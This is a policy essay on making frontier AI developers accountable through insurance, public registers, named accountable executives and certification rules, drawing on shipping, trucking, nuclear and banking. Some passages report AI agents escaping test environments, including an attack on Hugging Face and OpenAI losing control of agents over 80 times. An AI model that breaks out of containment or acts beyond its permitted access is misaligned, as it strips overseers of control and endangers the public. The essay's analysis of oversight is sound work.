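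Sharing liability would give rivals a reason to watch each other. Suppose the developer in the example had four competitors, each also worth $100 billion, and all four had to help pay for its disaster. If it spent the $100 million on precautions, each competitor would save $50 million a year, so they would have good reason to press it to do so, or even to contribute. But all five would have to let competitors inspect their security, and a disaster that frightened investors could sharply reduce the value of all five just when victims needed the money.

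### Would insurers make developers safer?

Insurers have made some technologies safer, because fewer accidents mean fewer claims. Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, and car insurers set up an institute whose crash ratings influenced vehicle design. Supporters of AI insurance often cite both examples, as Trout, Dattani and Kvist do in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. Government rules and better engineering also made cars safer, so insurers can't be credited with the whole fall in road deaths.

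Insurance pricing for nuclear power is a closer parallel, because insurers had few past accidents to learn from. In the 1970s they estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while the government estimated one per 20,000. Only the insurers' estimate turned out to be within the right order of magnitude, according to Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*.

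Schwarcz and Wolff draw a more pessimistic lesson from cyber insurance. Insurers set most premiums by revenue or sector, and they had poor data because companies hid attacks they weren't legally required to report. Past attacks were also a weak guide to future ones. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and many clients' premiums doubled or tripled. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with AI. If a criminal uses a model to write malware, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved.

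They also doubt that insurers would know which safeguards to demand, since experts don't agree on them, or that insurers would insist on thorough inspections. Brokers and clients prefer light inspections, and an insurer that asks for too much may lose the client. Insurers therefore have a conflict of interest similar to that of auditors, which Weil's proposal reduces but doesn't remove. Some cyber insurers have supplied lawyers who kept the findings of investigations out of writing so that plaintiffs couldn't use them. This saved the insurers money on claims, but it meant that nobody learned from the investigations how to prevent later attacks.

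Trout accepts much of this but replies that cyber insurers have since improved. They now scan clients' systems continuously and generally insist on controls such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. AI is also easier to test than a reactor, because an insurer can cheaply attack a live model and see how it responds. Even a crude premium rises as a developer does more business, which discourages some risky activity.

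That last reply is weaker than it looks, because under a premium that rises with revenue, every developer pays more as it grows, but careful developers are not rewarded over careless ones.

The number of clients may matter more. Most cyber insurance consists of many policies too small to justify a detailed inspection. People in the industry told Trout that insurers pay far more attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. A frontier developer's policy could easily be that large, and its insurer could afford to send engineers. But a client that large can also refuse the inspection and insure itself through a captive insurer, so Trout wants any compulsory scheme to ban captives that serve a single developer.

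Trout's review of other catastrophes suggests that insurers price rare dangers fairly well once they have thought about them, but badly when taken by surprise, as with terrorism before the attacks of 11 September 2001. AI disasters now get plenty of attention, which is encouraging, but many insurers have responded by seeking exclusions.

Schwarcz and Wolff prefer laws that require companies to report risks and incidents, partly because the data would help insurers as well as regulators. A register could help settle the argument by also listing premiums. If two developers bought the same cover and the one with the worse safety record paid much more, insurers would evidently be taking safety into account. If premiums simply followed revenue, Schwarcz and Wolff would be right about AI too. Insurers and developers would probably resist publishing premiums, but a state office could collect them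 in confidence and publish the comparison.

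## Public records of insurance in shipping, trucking, nuclear power and company boards

Ships, trucks and nuclear reactors can all harm people who have never dealt with their owners, and anyone can look up some information about the owners' insurance. Canada used to require listed companies to publish details of their directors' liability insurance. The table compares the four systems.

| | Contents | Readers | Checks | False or missing entry |
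|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships (Equasis database) | Owner, manager, inspector, insurer, past inspections | Anyone with a free account | Each data provider answers for its own data | No penalty in the database, but ports can detain a ship without valid papers |
| US trucks | Insurer and amount of cover | Anyone | The insurer files the entry itself | The trucking company loses its permission to operate |
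| US reactors | Amount and source of insurance | Anyone who searches the regulator's files | The nuclear regulator | The owner breaks the terms of its licence |
| Canadian company boards | Price and limit of cover | Shareholders and the public | Securities regulators, if they look | Ordinary penalties for misleading shareholders |

### Ships

In December 1999 the tanker Erika broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. A month later, European maritime authorities agreed to build a single public database of ship safety, according to Marine Link's *Ship Safety Database Set Up To Prevent Future Erikas* (2000). The database, Equasis, opened in May 2000 and covered about 127,000 ships by 2022.

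An entry in the Equasis ship database lists the ship's owner, the company that manages its safety, its classification society, its liability insurer and its past inspections, according to Bellingcat's *Equasis*. A classification society is a private body that inspects a ship's hull and machinery and certifies that they meet technical standards, a role roughly like a safety auditor's. Most of the world's large ships get liability cover from protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, which are insurers jointly owned by shipowners.

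Equasis lists a ship's owner, inspector, insurer and manager on one page, which no AI law or bill would do for a developer. But it names a management company, not an accountable executive, and it does not give the insurance policy's limit or exclusions.

The container ship Dali hit Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge in March 2024 and killed six people. Users of the ship database Equasis could find its owner, Grace Ocean, and its Japanese classification society within minutes. The database also showed that the US Coast Guard had inspected the ship six months earlier and found no defects. Investigators later traced the ship's loss of power to a loose wire. The database helped identify whom to question after the accident, but its records gave no warning that the ship might fail.

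Public authorities run the shipping database Equasis, but it is not quite a register because shipowners have no duty to keep their entries complete. Equasis' *The World Merchant Fleet in 2017* includes among the database's founding principles that "there will be no legal pressure for industry to use it". More than 50 organisations supply the data, and Bellingcat warns that it can be wrong, incomplete or contradictory.

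The main insurers and classification societies send their own lists of ships to the Equasis database, so it is hard for an owner to falsely claim cover from a reputable insurer. A blank entry is harder to interpret. Equasis' *The 2022 World Merchant Fleet* found that the main insurance clubs covered 56% of ships above 500 gross tons. The other 44% might have had a smaller insurer, a commercial policy missing from the database, or no insurance at all.

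Some insurers publish more detail themselves. West P&I's *Vessel search* gives the start and end dates of each ship's compulsory cover for oil spills, wreck removal and claims by the crew. London P&I Club (2024) publishes a register that helps injured seafarers find out whether it insured their ship, sometimes many years earlier. For periods before February 2011, the register lists only ships that have since been the subject of a claim. An AI register that started late would also have incomplete records for earlier years.

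### Does an insurer's name predict an unsafe ship?

Port inspectors can detain a foreign ship until its owner fixes serious defects. In 2017, 8.36% of inspections of ships not insured by the main group of insurers ended in detention, compared with 1.73% for ships the group insured. In 2022, the rates were about 6% and 2%.

The insurer's name is therefore a useful warning sign, but this does not show that good insurers make ships safer, because the main clubs can turn away bad ships. The ships they insure are also much younger, with about 11% over 25 years old in 2022, compared with 51% of other ships.

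The link between a ship's classification society and its detention rate can depend on the ship's size. Among medium-sized ships, about 5% of inspections ended in detention when the ship was not classed by a member of the main international association of classification societies, compared with 2% when it was. Among the largest ships, the rate was about 1% for both groups.

European ports decide how often to inspect a ship partly by which classification society certified it. Under the Paris MoU, an agreement through which European countries and Canada share ship inspections, officials rate these societies by how often ships they certify are found to have serious defects. A ship whose society has a poor record is more likely to count as high-risk. Officials aim to inspect high-risk ships about every six months, but may leave low-risk ships for two or three years. A ship's risk level also depends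 on its age, type, flag and manager, but not on its insurer.

This gives owners a commercial reason to choose a strict society, because every inspection can delay a voyage. A regulator could apply the same idea to AI by ordering more repeat assessments of developers whose auditors had missed problems. It would have to rely more on judgment than on statistics, since each auditor would have only a few clients.

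French courts convicted RINA, the Italian classification society that had certified the Erika, and fined it €175,000. The licensed assessors in the FRONTIER Act would have much more legal protection.

Publishing these records has not brought steady improvement. The average detention rate in the Paris MoU's ports was 2.9% in 2019, according to The Maritime Executive. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives 4.25% for 2022, and the rate was still 4.03% in 2024. The pandemic interrupted inspections and maintenance, which may partly explain the rise, so these figures are weak evidence against publishing the records.

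### False certificates and the shadow fleet

Shipowners have a strong reason to carry insurance if ports turn away ships without it. CSIS notes that nearly all major oil terminals require liability cover. In 2012 the United States and its allies used this requirement against Iran by stopping insurers from covering its oil cargoes. Iranian exports fell sharply, partly because the European Union also stopped buying Iranian oil that year. Japan kept importing some by having its government insure the tankers.

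Sanctions also push shipowners towards worse insurers. Since December 2022, G7 countries have let their insurers cover shipments of Russian oil only if the oil sells below a price cap. Many old tankers with obscure owners and doubtful insurance now carry Russian oil as part of a "shadow fleet".

The main insurers' share of the largest ships had started to fall earlier, from 98% in 2017 to 94% in 2022. Of the 447 they did not cover in 2022, 318 were oil or chemical tankers. Earlier sanctions on Iran and Venezuela probably explain some of the decline.

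Some shipowners carry forged papers. In 2025 journalists and officials in Norway exposed Ro Marine, which had no licence to sell insurance but had issued insurance certificates to shadow fleet tankers. According to Shipping Telegraph, the Paris MoU has also warned that a growing number of ships fly the flags of countries that never registered them.

A port officer who looked up a Ro Marine client in Equasis would probably have found no insurer listed, but many properly insured ships also have blank entries. A register of AI developers could avoid this ambiguity by requiring either the insurer's name or "none".

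Forged proof of insurance is less likely among a dozen famous AI developers than among thousands of tankers. A developer is more likely to name a real insurer that has too little money to pay a large claim, so a register should list the regulator that supervises the insurer.

### Trucks

An American company that hauls freight for others across state lines must carry at least $750,000 of liability insurance for ordinary freight and $5 million for the most dangerous cargoes. The FMCSA, the federal agency that regulates trucking, publishes the insurance filings in a free database.

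The insurer's home office files the proof of cover, so a trucking company can't falsely claim to be covered by a well-known insurer. An insurer that wants to cancel must give the agency 30 days' notice, and the company loses its permission to operate if it doesn't replace the cover. Without similar rules, a developer on an AI register could buy a policy, file its details and cancel it a month later.

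The filing also changes what the insurer owes. According to FMCSA, the insurer's obligation to the public overrides exclusions in the policy. If a policy covers only named drivers and another driver hits a family's car, the insurer must still pay the family's court award, up to the legal minimum, and can then try to recover the money from the trucking company.

This would solve one of the worst problems with naming an AI developer's insurer, which is that the policy might exclude the disasters that worry the public. However, insurers would charge more for such a promise and might refuse to make it for catastrophes, so legislators would probably have to start with a modest guaranteed amount.

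A fixed insurance minimum can also become outdated. The minimum for trucks has been $750,000 since the 1980s, while prices have roughly tripled since 1985.

There is little evidence on whether publishing the filings prevents crashes, because compulsory insurance and publication came as part of the same system. There is better evidence of evasion by trucking companies with bad safety records, some of which close and register again under another name. Safety officials call these companies "chameleon carriers".

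In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that 1,136 new trucking applicants in 2010 showed signs of being existing companies that had re-registered to escape their safety records, up from 759 in 2005. About 18% of these applicants had severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new applicants. These companies could still have valid insurance entries. An AI register would need to link each developer to its predecessors and affiliates, so that a company could not lose its history by moving its models to a new subsidiary.

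### Nuclear reactors

The owner of a large American reactor must buy $500 million of liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. The two layers together provide roughly $16 billion. Congress created the system in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and Stetler uses it as a model for insuring AI.

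Reactor owners must prove to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that they have this protection. Every April they must also report the amount and source of a separate policy that pays to stabilise and clean up a damaged reactor. The Commission puts such filings in its public document library, so a reader can find out who insures a plant. Comparing all the plants would take a lot of searching because the information is spread across separate letters.

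Potential victims have less need to search for the right insurer, because a reactor's liability policy covers almost anyone who could be legally responsible, including its builder and suppliers. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers opened a local office within days and paid evacuated families' living expenses. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The victims benefited far more from the policy's standard terms than from public records.

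It is hard to judge a reactor's safety from its liability insurance, because every large plant must carry the same amount. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, inspects and grades the plants, and the companies' mutual insurer uses the grades to set premiums for insurance against damage to the plants themselves. These grades are more revealing, but the industry keeps them confidential so that staff will speak frankly to inspectors. Owners of safer plants can therefore pay lower premiums even though the public doesn't see the grades.

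### Insurance for directors and officers

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance mainly covers lawsuits by shareholders and regulators over how people ran a company. Griffith, in *D&O Insurance and the Ability of Shareholder Litigation to Deter*, describes three forms: cover that pays individuals when the company can't, cover that reimburses the company when it covers their losses, and cover that pays the company's own losses when shareholders sue it.

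Griffith (2006) argues in *Uncovering a Gatekeeper* that American securities law should require companies to publish the insurer's name, the premium, the limit and the retention (the part of a loss the company pays first). Insurers want to charge more to companies that shareholders are likely to sue, and shareholders are more likely to sue badly governed companies. The premium should therefore show what an insurer with money at stake thinks of the company's governance.

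If two software companies of the same size each bought $50 million of cover with a $1 million retention, but one paid $400,000 a year and the other $900,000, investors would have good reason to ask what the insurer had noticed about the second. They would learn little from the premium alone, because a company can pay more by buying more cover. Griffith also wants readers to allow for company size, industry and share price volatility.

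The SEC has not required companies to disclose their directors' and officers' insurance. Luo and Krivogorsky (2017), in *The materiality of directors' and officers' insurance information*, argued again for disclosure on the grounds that the information meets the SEC's own criteria. New York requires companies incorporated there to tell shareholders which insurer they use and what the policy costs, but not the coverage limit. The rule covers few large companies because most incorporate elsewhere.

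Canada's disclosure rules let researchers test whether premiums carry the information Griffith expects. John Core found in 2000 that Canadian companies with signs of weak governance paid higher premiums. Companies with unusually high premiums also tended to pay their chief executives more than company size and performance would explain. In 2012 Martin Boyer and Léa Stern found that newly listed Canadian companies that paid more per dollar of cover had worse share returns in their first year. Insurers evidently knew something useful about the companies, though investors could have used other clues.

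Chen Lin, Micah Officer and Hong Zou found in 2011 that Canadian companies with more directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance tended to make takeovers that investors liked less. The insurance may have made managers less careful, or managers planning risky deals may have bought more of it.

Baker and Griffith interviewed people in the directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance business for *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007). They found that insurers assess governance when they price a policy but do very little to monitor or improve it afterwards. Managers choose the insurance and have little desire to be supervised, and an insurer that made demands could lose the client. So the price may help investors spot a badly run company without doing much to improve how it is run.

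The price of directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance would be an indirect guide to AI safety. A catastrophe would probably lead shareholders to sue, but so would false sales figures. A high price at a listed developer might reflect either risk. Insurers also set D&O prices using data from thousands of companies and many past lawsuits, and they don't have comparable data for AI catastrophes.

### Would publishing the limit invite larger claims?

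The objection that a published limit becomes a target is partly right, because lawyers do look for it. *Finding Insurance Limits for Commercial Vehicles on the Web*, a post on the legal blog Day on Torts, directs them to the public trucking records. That shows the information is useful to plaintiffs, but not that it makes claims larger.

A 2015 study of Canadian companies by Stuart Gillan and Christine Panasian found that those with more directors' and officers' (D&O) cover were more likely to be sued. This fits the objection that cover attracts lawsuits, but companies that expect lawsuits also have a reason to buy more cover. Companies that paid higher premiums were also more likely to be sued, which suggests that insurers had spotted some of the risk before the lawsuits.

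Kathryn Zeiler and colleagues (2007) found that payments on medical malpractice claims in Texas rarely exceeded the doctor's policy limit, even when a jury had awarded more. The limits affected settlements without a public register because plaintiffs' lawyers could learn them after suing. Publishing the limits would therefore matter most to people deciding whether to sue.

The objection is weak for the largest developers. A lawyer whose clients have lost $5 billion will seek more than the $300 million a policy covers if the developer has far more money of its own. The objection is stronger for a small developer whose policy is most of what a victim could collect.

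Trucking insurers have to file proof only of the legally required amount, so a company with a $5 million policy may appear in the database with $750,000. An AI register could adopt the same compromise, publishing the guaranteed minimum and leaving any extra cover to be disclosed in court. That would tell potential victims how much money they could rely on without revealing the most an insurer might pay.

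## Naming the accountable executive

Insurance pays after a disaster and an audit may warn of one, but stopping a dangerous test or release requires someone inside the developer with the authority to do it. Several laws and proposals would require developers to name an accountable person or assign someone that role, but most would not require that person to have this authority.

### Four jobs behind one name

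Suppose a taxi firm gives the town hall the name of an employee, Ms Okafor. She might be a point of contact who passes on the town hall's letters, the safety officer who decides which cabs leave the garage, or the person who has certified in writing that the brakes work. Or she might be someone the authorities can fine or ban from the trade if the firm runs dangerous cabs.

A firm's contact person, the manager in charge and the person who signs its safety statement can be different people. Suppose a cab's brakes fail. If Ms Okafor is only the cab firm's contact, she forwards the complaint. If she runs the garage, the firm may sack her, though she may have broken no law. If she signed the safety statement, a court can usually punish her only if she knew it was false. Financial regulators in some countries can go further and punish a senior manager for running an area badly, even one who signed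 nothing. An accountable executive must have the garage manager's authority and face some personal consequences when things go wrong.

| Instrument | Who has a role | What they do | Would the public see the name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York disclosure statement | Three points of contact | Receive the state's inquiries | No |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Three points of contact | Receive federal inquiries | No |
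| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | Sign a yearly compliance statement | Not required |
| EU Code of Practice | Executives and a board-level body | Manage, monitor and oversee risk | Not required |
| White House accord | Independent board committee | Oversee controls and make sure problems get fixed | Not promised |
| National AI Charter framework | Executives and a chief safety officer | Certify safety every quarter; report to the board | Not specified |

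### What American laws and bills require

New York's register will contain only contacts, and the state will leave them out of the published list. The FRONTIER Act as introduced does the same, but its audit clause comes closer to covering who is in charge. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the compliance auditor must assess the developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who implement its frontier AI framework.

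The word "empowerment" is useful because an auditor could report that a developer has a head of safety whom nobody has to listen to. However, the bill does not expressly require the developer to appoint such a person or publish their name. The signatures it requires come from auditors, so the person who signs a statement about the developer's safety would work for another company.

The bill's fines for breaking its transparency rules can reach $1 million a day, but the developer pays them. WLRN reports that the government could also impose criminal penalties if a company defied an order to suspend dangerous development. Those penalties might apply to an executive who told staff to continue.

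California came closest to requiring an executive's signature by law. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers designate senior staff to ensure that employees followed the safety plan. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would also have signed a yearly compliance statement to the Attorney General. The statement would have had to describe how the signer had checked compliance, including the documents they had read and the outside parties they had relied on.

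An earlier draft of SB 1047 required the signed statement to be made under penalty of perjury. Critics said founders could go to prison for an honest mistake about what a model might do, although a statement is perjury only if the signer does not believe it. Senator Wiener removed the criminal penalty in August 2024 and kept civil ones. His later bill, SB 53, also dropped the signed statement.

The bills pending in December 2026 still focus on companies. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs promised civil penalties and emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act but did not mention a duty on executives. The published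 accounts of the revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act describe what a regulator could do to a developer, but not whether an executive would have to sign anything.

OpenAI's June 2026 proposal to Congress follows the same pattern, with auditors examining a developer's internal controls and governance structures. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the proposal treats liability for severe harm, which would give the other duties some force, as a single principle with no workable standard.

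### Europe's division of responsibility

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives the most detailed account of who should do what. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

Signatories commit to dividing responsibility for systemic risk across the organisation. A board committee or other independent body oversees risk management. Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their departments create. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors risk management, and must not also run research or product development. An internal or external party checks that the arrangement works. Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money,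 information and computing power.

The code's best idea is probably to separate the executive who creates the risk from the one who monitors it. A head of research who wants to finish a training run by Friday has a reason to find the safety tests satisfactory, so an executive with no stake in that deadline is better placed to judge the results.

But the code assigns these responsibilities to jobs, and a developer can comply without publishing who holds them. The regulator can ask for the names, but a victim or journalist would have to rely on whatever the company chose to say.

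### The White House accord's board committee

The leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists Sundar Pichai, Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang. President Trump published the page of signatures, so the public knows who made the promise. The accord has no legal force, but he called it morally binding.

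The accord has four layers. Each company is to control and monitor its own models, have an internal team check those controls, and hire an outside auditor. An independent board committee then receives reports from all three and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

A committee that must ensure problems are fixed has a harder task than one that only receives reports. The accord doesn't require companies to name their committee's members. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia could name them in the documents they send shareholders each year, which already name their directors. Anthropic listed its shares only in November 2026 and hasn't yet published its first such document.

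Independence is also harder to achieve at some companies than others. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so a director who blocked a model he wanted to release could lose their seat at the next election. A board committee also meets only a few times a year. It can review a test that went wrong afterward, but someone on staff has to be able to stop the test at any hour.

### Quarterly certificates under penalty of perjury

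Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter framework, released on 1 October 2026, would focus far more on individuals. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes it as a plan for legislation she has not yet introduced. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress to operate, and a new federal authority would charter smaller ones. Each charter would need renewal every ten years.

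Executives would sign safety and compliance certificates every quarter, under penalty of perjury. Each company would also need an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board. The board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has endorsed the plan.

Perjury carries up to five years in prison under federal law, but prosecutors must prove that the signer did not believe the statement. An executive who never asked awkward questions could therefore believe a false statement and sign it without committing perjury. The Supreme Court also held in 1973 that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if it misleads.

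Much therefore depends on the wording of the certificate. An optimistic executive could sincerely sign "We follow our safety framework" without checking. But "The security team approved every environment in which we tested a frontier model this quarter" is either true or false, and the executive would have to ask the security team before signing. Certificates this specific would be worth having even if prosecutors never brought a case.

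Jayapal's framework includes both an officer in charge of safety and executives who can go to prison for lying. They need not be the same people, and a chief safety officer who reports to the board may still be unable to stop a release. The bill's text would have to settle both points, and whether the public could read the certificates.

### The names developers volunteer

Some developers already name people in charge of safety. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier AI framework, created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the October 2024 version, the officer approves training and release decisions together with the chief executive, receives staff reports of violations, and tells the board about serious ones. That month, Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer.

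Kaplan has the standing to object to a release, which a junior safety manager would lack. But as chief science officer, he also helps build the models. Under the EU's code, an executive with research duties would count as an owner of the risk, so Anthropic would need another executive to monitor that risk.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders make the decisions. A board committee chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter can review those decisions. This committee has some legal backing. When California's Attorney General cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, he obtained a binding agreement that includes a committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises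 a Politico report.

Google DeepMind's framework refers to internal governance councils instead of individuals. An outsider could learn from it that somebody senior reviews dangerous capabilities, but not whom to question.

A company can remove a name from its website overnight, but a role written into its frontier AI framework is harder to abolish because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. If Anthropic released a model without its safety officer's approval while its framework still required that approval, the state could seek a penalty. The law penalizes a developer for ignoring its safety officer only if the developer chose to commit to having one.

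### Who answers in court today

Without special rules, a victim of an AI accident normally sues the company, which is responsible for what its employees do at work. An officer is personally liable to the victim mainly for fraud or for a wrong in which the officer took part, for example by ordering it, and not merely for being in charge.

Officers and directors also owe duties to the company. If they ignore a serious danger in bad faith, shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company instead of the victims. Delaware law governs OpenAI and Anthropic, and the state's courts set a high bar for such claims. In 2019 they let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board seemed to have no system for monitoring food safety. A 2023 ruling against a former McDonald's executive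 confirmed that officers have a similar duty within their own areas of responsibility.

The accord's committees may therefore matter in court despite being voluntary. Directors who set one up can show that they tried to monitor the danger. The minutes will also show what the directors knew, which would hurt them if they read a warning and did nothing. A public entry that assigned an officer a defined area would make it harder for that officer to argue later that someone else was responsible for the danger.

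The lawsuits over OpenAI show how plaintiffs proceed without a register entry naming the accountable executive. California sued on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His complaint names no individual, only the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 "Does", placeholders for parties the state may identify later, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

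The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, though courts can count violations in ways that produce much larger sums. The more important request is a court order that would change how OpenAI works. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

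Florida took the opposite approach in June, when it sued over harm to ChatGPT's users. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant. To hold him personally liable, the state will have to prove its allegations that he chose which ChatGPT features went into production and that he directed, approved and ratified the harmful conduct.

Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), a private suit from July 2026, names Altman, who is widely known, but lists the people who made the particular decisions only as ten "John Doe" employees and ten "John Doe" investors.

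### Hard cases

When several groups share a decision, there may be no one person responsible for it. Suppose a committee approves a test of a model's hacking skills on condition that monitoring is in place. The infrastructure team records that monitoring is planned, and a third group schedules the test, believing that monitoring is already working. The agents being tested escape, and each group can show that it did its part. The register should therefore list defined areas, such as training, internal testing and release, and name one person accountable for each, rather than name all the groups involved. A developer that listed only release decisions would have had nobody listed as accountable for the Hugging Face attack, which began with a test of an unreleased model.

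A register may name an officer who cannot stop a release, such as a head of safety who can only advise against it. The entry should name the person who can block a release and state who can overrule that person. If the chief executive overrules the head of safety, the chief executive is accountable for that release. Regulators could check this power by asking how often the officer has delayed a release in the past two years, and what happened next.

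An officer may have power but little to lose personally. Delaware law lets a company pay an officer's damages and legal costs if the officer acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct served the company. Directors' and officers' insurance can pay in some cases where the company can't. If a regulator fines an officer $1 million and the company lawfully reimburses it, the officer suffers some worry and possibly a damaged reputation, but no financial loss. Legislators could forbid reimbursement of such fines, though a company could offset much of the loss with a larger bonus the next year. A ban on holding a similar job is harder to compensate for, and may worry a rich executive more than a fine would.

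An accountable officer may also leave before harm appears. Suppose an officer approves a flawed test environment in March and resigns in June, and agents break out of it in July. A register of current officers would list only the successor, who had been in the job for three weeks. Entries should therefore include start and end dates and stay on file for at least five years. Departing officers could also hand over a signed list of known problems, which would protect their successors and discourage officers from resigning to avoid blame.

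Some resignations are warning signs. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future superintelligent systems, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products. If a register showed three safety officers in two years at one developer, readers would have reason to ask why, even if none of the three could speak freely.

### Would the register just supply a scapegoat?

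One objection is that a catastrophe usually has many causes, and naming one person publicly gives the company a scapegoat. The chief executive could set an impossible deadline and then dismiss the safety officer for failing to meet it safely. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a related problem, in which a person takes the blame for the failure of an automated system that they barely controlled. Talented people might also refuse the job, leaving it to someone with less judgment or more appetite for risk.

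The best way to keep a company from listing a junior employee as the accountable executive is to require the entry to name whoever can stop the test or release. The company could then list a junior employee only by giving that employee a veto. Any area the company leaves unassigned could fall to the chief executive by default, which would give chief executives a strong reason to make sure every area is assigned. An entry in the register wouldn't prove fault, and a court would still have to decide what the person knew and could have done.

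People also assign blame when there is no register. Florida and the plaintiff in the Winters case both sued Altman, and the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) names him in its headline, although the subpoena it announced demands answers from OpenAI. Altman may well deserve some of this attention, but outsiders who know only one name will use it, whoever approved the test. A record of who held which powers could clear people as well as implicate them.

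The reply works less well against the deadline problem. A safety officer with a formal veto may know that using it twice will end their career, and the file will not name whoever set the deadline. Letting the officer submit a written objection to the regulator, as a dismissed auditor might, would at least record the officer's account, though submitting one while still employed would take courage.

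## Named senior managers and chief executives' certifications in finance

Since 2016, British banks have had to name an accountable executive for each part of their business. Chief executives of companies listed in the United States have had to certify their companies' accounts since 2002. In both countries, these executives can lose money or their careers, and a chief executive who signs a false certificate in the United States can go to prison. Some AI proposals would apply similar rules to developers' executives.

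### How the British regime works

In 2012 Barclays admitted trying to manipulate Libor, an interest rate used to price loans around the world. Parliament responded by setting up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which reported in June 2013. It found that senior bankers had avoided blame for the 2008 financial crisis and later scandals by saying that they hadn't known what was happening, or that a committee had made the decision. Executives were safest when they didn't know about a problem, so they had a reason not to ask.

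Parliament created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime in a 2013 banking law. Two regulators run it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks whether banks and insurers are financially sound. The FCA (2014) consulted on the detailed rules, and the regime began with banks in March 2016. It now covers most financial firms.

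Before a UK bank appoints someone to run its mortgage business, it checks that the candidate is honest, competent and not in financial trouble, and gets references from earlier employers. It then asks the regulators to approve the candidate, and they can refuse. The law gives them three months to decide. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) proposes cutting this to two months, which the regulators already aim for.

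The application includes a statement of responsibilities, which lists the parts of the bank that Marsh will manage. The bank must also draw up a responsibilities map showing how all its senior managers' statements fit together. If nobody is responsible for preventing fraud, the map should show it.

Suppose the bank then breaks the rules by selling thousands of people mortgages they can't afford. The regulator can fine or ban Marsh if it proves that she did not take the steps a reasonable person in her job would have taken. This "duty of responsibility" took effect on 10 May 2016, according to the FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017). Doyle Clayton's *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation* explains that the test is objective, so Marsh can't avoid liability by showing that she did her honest but inadequate best. The 2013 law would have made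 her prove that she had acted reasonably, but Parliament moved the burden of proof to the regulator before that rule took effect.

Less senior staff who could do serious harm, such as traders, don't need the regulators' approval, but their employer must certify every year that they are fit for the job. Senior managers whose reckless decisions cause a bank to fail can be imprisoned for up to seven years, but no court has convicted anyone of this offence.

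### What the public can look up

| Record | Public | Regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Senior manager's name, type of role, dates, employers and any penalties | Yes, in a free online register | Yes |
| Statement of responsibilities | No | Yes |
| Responsibilities map | No | Yes |
| Names of certified staff | Yes, in a directory that the FCA plans to close | Yes |
| Current investigations | Usually not | Yes |

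A customer who looked up Marsh would find that she was "head of a key business area" at the bank. The entry doesn't say which area, the detail that makes a senior manager accountable. It is still more useful than New York's planned list of AI developers, which will not name anyone inside a company.

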